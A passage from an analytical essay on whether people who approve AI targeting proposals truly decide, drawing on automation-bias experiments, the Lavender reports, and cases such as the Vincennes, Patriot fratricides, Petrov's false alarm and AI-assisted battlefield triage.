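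Several people are therefore answerable for the record of the school, whatever an inquiry decides about blame. The agency's staff can explain why the entry was not updated after an analyst noticed the changes. The commanders can explain why they bypassed the warnings. If staff cuts left too few people to check, whoever ordered the cuts can explain that decision. Just Security argues that a war crimes charge would probably fail because nobody in the chain appears to have known that the building was a school. Dereliction of duty is a more realistic charge because it requires only negligence. But a prosecutor would have to tie the negligence to a particular person, and the evidence for that is in a report the Pentagon has not released.

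## Does a person who approves a machine's proposal make the decision?

Better records might have saved the school in Minab, but the advisory-only view requires more than reliable data. A person must also understand the machine's proposal and decide whether to act on it. When the officer who has one minute to judge a strike on a supposed headquarters presses "approve", she helps cause the strike, and the army's procedure names her as the person who decided. But whether she really decided depends on what she was able to do in that minute.

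### What deciding requires

To make the decision herself, an officer who approves a proposed strike needs real alternatives. If the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", an officer who is merely uneasy cannot ask for another pass of the drone. She also needs to understand the reasons for and against the strike, including what the army would gain from it and who might be in the building, and she needs time to weigh them. She needs to be able to refuse in practice as well as on paper. If she has to write a report for every rejection but not for an approval, she has less power to refuse than the procedure suggests. She also needs some information that does not come from the system that proposed the strike.

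One way to test whether she made the decision is to ask whether she would still have approved the same proposal if the building had been a clinic. If so, her approval did not depend on the facts that mattered. An army can check its records for the same problem. If a system is wrong about one target in ten and its reviewers reject one proposal in a thousand, they catch at most one error in a hundred.

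Officers have always approved strikes on the word of others. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter for a US defence institute, holds that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is ethically the same as ordering fire on an unverified report. That seems right if the officer had a chance to check. But she can ask a human analyst how he knows, she may have learned over several months that he exaggerates, and he has to answer for what he told her. With a machine, she has no such person to question, and she could not question anyone much in a minute.

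### Three kinds of understanding

Understanding a proposal can mean knowing how the model works, why it made that proposal, or when it tends to be wrong.

Nobody fully knows how a large learned model works. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish two ways a system can be opaque. It is opaque in practice if it has too many parts for anyone to examine, or if engineers replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it. It is opaque in principle if nobody could work out what its internal layers represent. They think virtually all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Even an engineer who knew every parameter would not know whether there were children in the building, so this opacity matters less to the officer than one might expect.

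An officer who asks why the system made a proposal may want to know what caused the output or what would justify the strike. Suppose the system marked a building because trucks arrive there at night and someone inside has telephoned an enemy commander. The officer can check both facts, and they count in favour of the proposal. If the real cause was that the roof resembles roofs in the training images, she would want to know that so she could ignore the proposal. But an explanation that the system generates may not give the real cause, and even an accurate explanation can mislead. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), explanations that are simplistic and hard to process can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

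Knowing when the system tends to be wrong is the most useful of the three. If the officer knows that it often mistakes bakeries for headquarters, because bakeries also receive trucks at night, she knows what to look for in the video. Wood and Rebera compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who knows no neuroscience but can tell from small signs what the animal is about to do. They think someone who does not know what mistakes a system might make should not use it, and someone who knows a little should restrict where and when it operates. Filler likewise thinks that a commander who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it.

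The comparison with animals is imperfect because a handler may work with one dog for years, while engineers may retrain a model every few weeks, and each new version may make different mistakes. An army that relies on its officers' familiarity with a system would have to test every version and tell the officers what had changed, or update the system less often.

The officer therefore needs to know what errors the system typically makes and to have evidence about this building that she can check, but she does not need to understand how neural networks work.

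Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a resource that runs down with fatigue and stress. They advise commanders to use an opaque system only if they would otherwise run out of judgement before making all their important decisions. In their view, a commander who has delegated tasks should end the day with almost none left, since otherwise she delegated too much. Attention is limited, but a commander who followed this advice exactly would have no reserve if the enemy attacked that evening. Tired people are also poor judges of how tired they are, so it would be safer for someone else to set a limit in advance.

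### Brilliant advice that nobody can follow

Some proposals may be good for reasons that no person can see. Thomas Simpson discusses this possibility in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played its 37th move in the second game. Fan Hui, the European champion, said afterwards that people never play such a move because it is bad. Later commentators judged that the move had won the game.

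Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects it from systems that advise military headquarters. For example, a system might recommend sending a tank into a town, where commanders normally send infantry because tanks are vulnerable in narrow streets. It may have calculated that there are hardly any enemy infantry nearby and that a fast tank could secure a vital bridge, but the commander sees only the danger to the tank.

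The commander cannot assess the plan on its merits, because it contradicts the principles she would use to judge it. She can rely only on the system's general record of reliability, which is mainly the responsibility of the people who tested it and approved it for use. Simpson concludes that if she uses the system as her guidance directs and the plan goes badly, she is not to blame. The people who authorised and regulate the system may be, but if they weighed its risks properly, perhaps nobody is. There can therefore be a "blameworthiness gap" even with a human in the loop. He thinks the same is true when the advice is unsurprising, and that commanders would not deserve praise for good results either.

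Proposals that a commander does not understand are a serious problem for the advisory-only view. If she rejects them all, she gives up the plans most likely to surprise the enemy, but if she accepts them because of the system's record, she has not met the requirement to understand what she approves.

However, the argument is weaker in war than in Go. AlphaGo had practised against itself thousands of times under fixed rules, with a clear winner each time. Simpson admits that an army cannot train against its actual enemy, who will also adapt. The commander may be unable to tell a brilliant plan from a flawed one, and surprising plans least resemble the cases in which the system has proved reliable.

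The argument is also about whether a plan will work, not whether it is lawful. A commander can accept an odd plan for moving tanks because the system has a good record, and still insist on seeing who is in a building before she bombs it. If children are visible in the video, someone else's approval of the software does not excuse bombing the building.

### What people do with a machine's advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how readily people defer to a machine about killing. Each participant saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant chose again and then decided whether to fire a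 missile. Everyone did this twelve times, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children and a warning from the robot that it was fallible.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, university sample | 423, online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
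| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Almost nobody changed their answer when the robot agreed with them. Holbrook and colleagues describe changing an answer when the robot disagreed as overtrust, although they note that the task does not resemble real targeting and that the participants were not soldiers. The word is a little harsh. People who changed their minds had been less confident to begin with, and in the second experiment participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If you have forgotten a symbol and think your partner has a better memory, it makes sense to defer. But the participants did not know how often the robot was wrong and had no way to check.

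The second experiment also found that advice was slightly more persuasive when the machine talked to participants, which matters if armies use language models as advisers. Participants changed their identification in 68 to 69 per cent of cases when a talking robot disagreed with them, and in 65 per cent when the machine only displayed its verdict in a text box.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task that participants could often check for themselves. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned which features distinguished their own side's aircraft from the enemy's, then classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random. They changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds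 with advice.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent probability of changing their answer after advice from the AI system. The probability was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The figures need care because a person who switches to the right answer is not biased, and because there were few experts, with only 25 respondents answering both questions about AI correctly.

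Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. This time they distinguished between following right advice and following wrong advice, using only the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough detail to work out the answer. Of all the cases in which the AI system contradicted their first answer, rightly or wrongly, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and civilians in 9.0 per cent. When only rounds with wrong advice were counted, and differences such as skill at the task were adjusted for, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

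The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the study cannot establish this. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

Both groups were much more likely to make the opposite mistake. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of the cases in which the system contradicted them, and civilians in 45.1 per cent. Rejecting correct advice can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

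The most likely reason Holbrook's participants gave way so much more often is that they had nothing to check the advice against. An Australian Army paper, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, reports a result that fits this explanation. In 2024 experiments, people decided whether to shoot, with or without help from a system that interpreted images. In simple situations, where they were confident of what they saw, the system made no significant difference.

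In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino and colleagues, 2025), military cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack when there was a risk of collateral damage. According to the study's preprint, they worked without AI, with an aggressive AI system and with a conservative one. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible with either system. An indirect measure of their sense of agency nevertheless rose in the difficult cases, so they had not simply become detached. Officers who feel less responsible may be less careful, even though their actual responsibility is unchanged.

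People may not notice this influence. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 US military cadets work for three months with an adviser, either a humanoid robot or a person. Some cadets changed their view of an ethical dilemma after hearing the adviser's recommendation. When it then recommended giving priority to protecting civilians, most of these cadets changed again, often back to their original view. Yet the cadets who had worked with the robot were dismissive of it. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and none described following it blindly. An army that wants to know whether its officers defer to a system should therefore observe their decisions as well as ask them.

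### Lavender

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported on an Israeli system called Lavender, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war in Gaza, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army treated its output almost as if it were a human decision. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. According to the report, the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten, which would mean some 3,700 people if that rate held for the whole list.

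The Israeli army denied this, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, also think the claim about seconds was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders had accepted.

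If the officers' account is accurate, the reviewers hardly decided anything. Checking that a target is a man cannot reveal that he has been misidentified, so they would have approved nearly all the mistaken identifications along with the correct ones. If Kahn and colleagues' account is accurate, commanders made a crucial decision when they chose how much confidence to require, before an analyst looked at any name. They would be responsible for that choice, whatever the analysts did afterwards.

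### The arithmetic of review

Whether people can review a machine's proposals properly depends partly on staffing. An army that wanted to review 1,000 new targets in a day, roughly the pace of strikes on the first day of the war with Iran, would need 500 hours of work at 30 minutes per target. That would require about 21 reviewers working at any given time, around the clock.

| Time for each target | Hours of work | Reviewers at work round the clock | Staff on eight-hour shifts |
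|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1, for part of the day | 1 |
| 1 minute | 16.7 | 1, for most of the day | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 21 | 63 |
| 30 minutes, by two people separately | 1,000 | 42 | 125 |

These figures leave out meals, illness and days off. They are also based on work arriving evenly, but a real headquarters might receive half of it early in the morning.

Armies buy these systems partly to save staff. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with twenty people using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of the saving was presumably in clerical work that people don't need to do. But in a twelve-hour shift spent on nothing else, twenty people could give each of 1,000 targets only about 14 minutes of one person's time.

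### The moral crumple zone

If the building turns out to be full of civilians, investigators will find the officer's name on the approval. The American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system she had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

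One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. The light indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Thinking there was too much water in the reactor, the operators reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. They had acted on what the panel showed them, though it was easy to call this operator error.

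Other people can escape blame too. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) discuss AI systems that advise governments on whether to go to war. They argue that when such systems fail, people tend to blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrators, who fit the technology into the organisation. In the officer's headquarters, an integrator may have decided that her screen would show the system's confidence but not the age of its data.

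In an extreme example from Simpson, an operator must hold down a button while a ship's defences strike 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds. She is in the loop, but he thinks it would be exploitative to hold her liable for mistakes, because she has neither the time nor the awareness to make an informed decision. Filler uses the term "moral car washing" for a corresponding temptation among senior leaders, who can push accountability down to their subordinates by claiming that they lacked knowledge or control.

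Filler himself holds that responsibility follows authority. The US Navy removes a captain from command if her ship has a negligent collision, even if she was asleep, because she was responsible for organising a crew that could sail safely without her. The officer at the screen has no comparable authority. She did not choose the system, the information on the display or the one-minute limit, so by Filler's principle most of the responsibility lies with those above her.

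People also use machines to avoid responsibility, so not every operator is a scapegoat. In an experiment described in *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants divided money between themselves and someone else, and those who involved an AI system gave away significantly less. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) warns that users may excuse harmful outcomes by saying "the system decided".

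Investigators can tell the two situations apart by asking what the officer could have done. If she had half an hour and live video but did not watch it, she is at fault. If the procedure gave her a minute and no video, they should question whoever wrote the procedure. She may still bear some blame for approving a strike she knew she could not judge, unless she had no real option to refuse.

### What a log can and cannot prove

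Armies often promise that they can trace every decision. Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. A log might show that the system proposed a strike at 10:41:07 with a confidence of 0.93, and that an officer approved it 45 seconds later. This would prove that she pressed the button, but not that she understood the proposal or could have rejected it, or that proposals with a confidence of 0.93 are right 93 per cent of the time.

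A better log would also record which images she opened, how old they were, what warnings appeared and how many proposals she had already judged that day. This could help her as well as her accusers. If it showed that she had approved 400 strikes that morning at 45 seconds each, it would be evidence against whoever set the schedule. Filler points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, while a machine can keep a detailed record of the information it used and the options it rejected.

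Holding people accountable for a death takes more than a record of it. Someone with enough authority has to read the log, question the people it names and impose consequences if their answers are inadequate. If an army keeps perfect logs but never publishes or acts on them, its decisions can be traced, but nobody has to answer for them.

### What might help

Independent checks have the best evidence behind them. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for themselves before they receive a machine's advice, and cite an experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues used this general approach to reduce overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's own participants always answered before the robot spoke, with no time limit, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed. Committing to an answer first does not help much if you have nothing to check it against. Fresh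 video, or a second analyst who has not seen the proposal and does not rely on the same records, would probably help more.

An army could also require officers to record their reasons. In a flight-simulation experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer automation errors if they expected to account for their overall performance or their accuracy. This might also work for officers approving strikes, but that is a guess. A "target verified" checkbox would add little, but asking for one fact the officer had confirmed outside the system would at least require her to look for one. She should have to give reasons for approvals as well as rejections, so that approving is not the easier choice.

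Quotas would limit how many proposals one person may review in a shift. American regulations set a similar limit for laboratory workers who examine cervical smears for signs of cancer. These workers may screen at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and must take at least eight hours to screen that many. The rule followed reports in the 1980s that overworked laboratories were missing cancers. The case for quotas in targeting rests on the arithmetic and on comparisons like this one, rather than on military trials. A quota also would not help an officer who has enough time but no information.

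Some direct evidence supports training with known errors. In a 2008 experiment with 24 participants, Bahner and colleagues used a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. People who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though the training did not remove the risk completely. The West Point results are consistent with this finding but do not prove that training was the cause. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (2026) recommends training for specific contexts and systems that help users calibrate their trust.

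One lesson at the start of a career is unlikely to be enough, because people find it hard to stay alert for rare mistakes. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for an object missed it 7 per cent of the time when it was in half the images, but 30 per cent when it was in one in a hundred. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation errors with a system that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving the machine can therefore make its human reviewer less useful.

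Airports test their screeners by inserting false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures they examine. A headquarters could test an officer in the same way, by mixing false proposals with the real ones she reviews. Suppose it hides 20 among 1,000 real proposals, and she rejects five of the 20. She is catching about a quarter of the errors. If she also correctly rejects ten of the real proposals, there were probably about 40 real errors, and she approved about 30 of them. The estimate is good only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The software would also have to block every planted target automatically, in case she approved it.

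## What should a machine do when there is no time for a person to decide?

Fresh video, a second analyst and a limit on workload help an officer only if she has time to use them. In some emergencies she has none, and this is the most serious difficulty for the view that machines should only advise. If someone requires a machine to wait for a person's decision, others may die as a result of that choice.

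Many American F-16 fighters carry a system that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In 2016 a trainee pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. If it had proposed a climb and waited for his approval, he would almost certainly have died. Waiting also leads to deaths in battle. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship had an automatic gun for shooting down such missiles, but the crew had left it on standby.

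Sparrow expected the pace of combat and unreliable communications to push people out of the decision. As missiles and sensors improve, a pilot may have less time to save himself than a human being needs to decide. A weapon that needs approval also needs a link to its supervisor, and an enemy can jam that link, or terrain or weather can interrupt it. Sparrow adds that once one country can field weapons that don't need approval, every other country has a powerful incentive to do the same.

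A lack of time and a lost radio link call for different answers. An incoming missile leaves no time for a person to decide, but a drone that has lost its link can often circle, fly home or land. The mission may fail as a result, which is serious, especially if soldiers on the ground were relying on the drone. But the army does not have to let the drone choose a new target just because the link has failed.

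### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he fired. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought Rogers had less than a minute for the decision itself.

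The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and displays, correctly tracked the aircraft as it climbed. But an operator also briefly picked up an identification signal of a kind that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The signal may have come from a military aircraft at the airport, because the equipment kept monitoring that area until somebody adjusted it by hand. Another sailor then reported several times that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Medical experts suggested that he was so sure of an attack that his mind rejected data that did not fit. The officer in charge of air defence passed the sailor's report to the captain without checking the screen in front of him.

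The official investigation does not support Kahn and colleagues' claim that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that people still had to judge this. Aegis had accurate data, but the large displays in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. Crowe recommended looking into a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

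When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the operators. But the Pentagon ultimately blamed nobody on the ship. Crist had given the air-defence officer a letter of censure for failing to check what he told the captain, but the defence secretary withdrew it on Crowe's advice. Crowe found no culpable conduct on board and held Iran principally responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a gunfight. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the United States had apologised and offered to compensate the families.

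The Navy had been harder on the officers of the *Stark*. It reprimanded the captain and another officer for failing to defend the ship, and both left the service. Commanders in the Gulf also received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at. A captain in 1988 therefore had good reason to think that wrongly holding fire was more dangerous than wrongly firing, for his career as well as for his crew.

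### The Patriot batteries

The American Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on air defence, describes its two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to confuse with the target.

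On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew fired, killing both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about one minute to decide and that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence, that the Tornado's friend-or-foe identification had failed, and that no single cause was to blame.

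Commanders then tried to give themselves a chance to check each target before launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but a battery in automatic mode fired once its launcher was ready. With no missile there to hit, the interceptor locked on to an American F-18 and killed the pilot.

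An army board recommended a reprimand for that officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair, since the crews did what the army had trained them to do. He had warned of such accidents in a 1992 paper. After the second accident, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. This effectively removed Patriot from the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Luckily, no more missiles came.

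Patriot also did what the army had bought it for. The Defense Science Board (2005) reported that batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same month, so the two wrong engagements amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that they made up 18 per cent of all Patriot engagements.

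### Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It then reported four more and rated the warning highly reliable. Within about five minutes, Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellites' warning.

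Petrov could not launch anything himself, but his report would have gone to leaders who could. His superiors later reprimanded him for not filling in his log during the alarm, and he pointed out that he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

Petrov's own account casts doubt on the often-cited lesson of his case, that a human being will see sense where a machine does not. He put his confidence at about fifty-fifty, and he told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues, who had purely military educations, would have reported an attack. On the *Vincennes*, people made the wrong judgment even though the data were correct.

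Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles would not have helped in November 1979, when a training scenario on American computers made it look as if the Soviet Union had launched an all-out attack. Officers ruled it out within minutes because the satellites and radars themselves showed nothing. Petrov, too, could expect radar to detect any real missiles a few minutes later, so waiting added little risk for his country, whereas Rogers believed his ship might not survive if he waited.

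### How likely must an attack be?

Someone in Rogers' position has to weigh the harm of shooting down a harmless aircraft, *C*, against the harm of failing to stop an attack, *M*. Let *p* be the probability that the approaching aircraft is attacking. Firing has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and holding fire has an expected harm of *p* × *M*. Firing therefore has the lower expected harm when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *M*).

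With 290 people in the airliner and about 350 on the ship, the threshold is 290/640, or about 0.45, so the captain should fire even if he thinks an attack is slightly less likely than not. But this result depends on assumptions that he can't get from radar.

| Assumption | *C* | *M* | Fire if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lives count equally, and a hit would kill the whole crew | 290 | 350 | 0.45 |
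| A hit would kill as many people as died on the *Stark* | 290 | 37 | 0.89 |
| The whole crew would die, and the captain's own sailors count double | 290 | 700 | 0.29 |
| The whole crew would die, and civilians count double | 580 | 350 | 0.62 |

If the probability of an attack is 0.5, a machine with the first or third setting shoots down the aircraft, and a machine with the second or fourth holds its fire. Whoever chose the numbers has decided whether the passengers live, perhaps months before the flight. Others can ask that person to justify counting a sailor's life for more than a passenger's, or for less because the sailor accepted the risks of war.

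Written rules can set a threshold without numbers. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe said that Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft had *not* come to join the battle. In other words, Rogers treated the aircraft as hostile until it was proven harmless, a low threshold in a region that at least 1,775 commercial flights crossed in a week.

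The calculation also leaves out the option of getting more information. Rogers used it once, when he held his fire at 20 miles although he had permission to shoot. The air-defence officer needed only a second or two to look at his screen. A machine that showed the captain the word "climbing" in large letters would have left the decision to him and might have saved everyone on the airliner.

### Deciding in advance

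If a missile will arrive in seconds, even a glance at a screen may take too long. Navies therefore let some defences fire by themselves, within limits that people set beforehand. Many warships, for example, carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the crew switches to automatic when it expects an attack. The radar searches the area around the ship, and a computer checks whether an object is moving fast enough and on the right course to be a threat. If so, the gun fires until it destroys the object or a sailor stops it.

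Letting a machine fire without waiting for a person's decision is much easier to justify when there are limits on place, time and type of target. A gun with a range of a few kilometres cannot hit an airliner over the horizon. If it operates for an hour, the captain who switched it on probably still knows what is nearby. If it can fire only at fast objects on a collision course, fishing boats and most passing aircraft are excluded. The American directive on autonomy does not require its senior-level review for weapons that defend crewed ships and bases in this way, provided that an operator supervises them and they do not select people as targets.

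How well the limits work depends on how carefully people set them. During an exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down the American aircraft that was towing its practice target, though both airmen survived. British investigators found that Patriot's computer used generic criteria to recognise anti-radiation missiles, and that these should have been much tighter given what was known about Iraq's weapons. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

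One test of whether a person who only set a weapon's limits decided to fire is to imagine showing her the target just before the shot and asking whether she meant the weapon to fire at targets like it. A captain who switched on the Phalanx off a hostile coast would say yes to almost any missile diving at the ship. The people who wrote the Patriot criteria would have said no to a British aircraft on its way home. They had accepted a risk of errors and were answerable for it, but no one had decided that a Patriot should fire at a friendly aircraft.

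The test also shows why some limits are too loose. Johnson's landmine has a fixed place but no time limit. An order to destroy enemy vehicles anywhere in a province during the next month leaves open whether to attack an army ambulance or a truck that soldiers have abandoned to refugees. Such an order is no more specific if a general agrees in advance to take the blame.

Doctors face a similar question when an unconscious patient has refused resuscitation in writing. They treat the refusal as her own decision because she specified when it would apply and could have withdrawn it while she was well. Likewise, somebody should be able to cancel an advance decision to fire when circumstances change, and the decision should expire after a set time. The comparison is imperfect because the patient decided about her own life, while the passengers on Flight 655 had not agreed to anything.

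### Attack, defence and acts that people can undo

The case for automatic action is strongest in defence, because the enemy chooses when a missile arrives. An army planning an attack can usually choose when to strike, and can wait if it needs more time to check a target. Some attacks can't wait, such as a strike on a mobile launcher that is about to fire at a city, but such a strike is also a kind of defence.

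It is not enough for a weapon to be defensive, because the crew of the *Vincennes* thought they were defending their ship when they shot down an airliner. It matters more whether people could be inside the target. An approaching aircraft may be full of people, whereas an incoming missile has nobody inside. A false alarm about a missile may waste only some ammunition if nothing else is in the line of fire.

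A machine also needs less permission for acts that people can undo. The F-16's system gives the controls back after a few seconds. A ship's computer could sound an alarm, propose a turn or repeat a radio warning while the captain thinks. Some reversible acts are still risky. The *Vincennes* pointed its fire-control radar at the airliner, and the pilot of a real fighter might have taken that for the start of an attack. But people usually have time to correct such mistakes.

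### Who gets treated first?

Medical emergencies show the harm that waiting can do, without the complication of an enemy. A medic with 50 casualties after an explosion cannot treat everyone at once, so she has to decide whom to treat first, which is called triage. The *DTC Challenge Program Summary* (2026) from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes a competition to find and prioritise casualties faster, with finals scheduled for November 2026. DARPA expects that working faster will save lives.

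DARPA's In the Moment programme studies when medics would let a machine make difficult choices. Turek (2024), of DARPA, explains that the programme measures trust by people's willingness to delegate such decisions. Researchers give a medic a series of dilemmas to find out, for example, how much a patient's blame for what happened affects her decisions. They then build an AI system that decides as she would.

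*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, written by Kitware, one of the contractors, describes a way to match a system's choices to a medic's values. A language model scores how strongly each option reflects a given attribute, and the system picks the option whose score is closest to the medic's. If the medic's score for "merit" is 0.8, and treating the victim of an attack first scores 0.9 while treating the attacker first scores 0.1, the system treats the victim first. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a related system that takes instructions in ordinary language. With its "moral desert" setting on high, it chose to treat a person who had tried to stop a thief before treating the thief. The moral choice is in the setting, much as it is in *C* and *M* for a weapon.

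McVay, de Visser and colleagues report the latest results in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They tested 64 US military medical staff, most of whom were combat medics. When participants had to delegate to either a system aligned with particular attributes or an unaligned one, they chose the aligned system 85 per cent of the time, meeting the programme's target. Participants tended to trust a system more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was modest (about 0.22), so similarity explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

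Both options in that choice were machines, so the figure does not show how many medics would rather have kept the decision. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* reports that participants in British trials in October 2025 learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were assessing was an AI system. Withholding this was a sensible way to isolate the effect of shared priorities, but someone who would delegate to a like-minded colleague might still refuse to delegate to a program.

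A deeper problem with copying a medic's preferences is that some of them may be wrong. One attribute in the American study was how far a medic favours casualties from her own unit. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may determine the order of treatment. A system that copied a medic's loyalty to her unit could break this rule after every explosion, and other medics who shared that loyalty might trust the system more because of it. The British trial applied this preference as a tie-breaker between comparable injuries, but even then an army should decide openly whether it wants that tie-breaker.

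The data may also be poor. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disasters, cites an experiment in which a drone's heart-rate measurements were off by 14.3 beats per minute overall and failed in a third of recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected them. If the operator's screen reduces such measurements to one confidence score, and the log records only that she approved a category, she will probably get the blame for an error she could not see. People under rubble may never appear on the screen, so a faster system can move help towards those who are easiest to detect.

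Longo would let a swarm search, map and detect hazards by itself, but would leave people in charge of rescue priorities, the risks that responders take, and exceptional cases. That division is reasonable when somebody is available to decide. In a disaster with hundreds of casualties and three medics, a machine may have to set the initial order of treatment, because otherwise the order will depend on who is nearest or loudest. The medics can then change it as they reach people. One remote triage system that Longo describes has a separate violet category for people whom it would be unethical to declare dead from a distance. Its designers let the machine sort people quickly but did not let it declare them dead, which could end the search for help.

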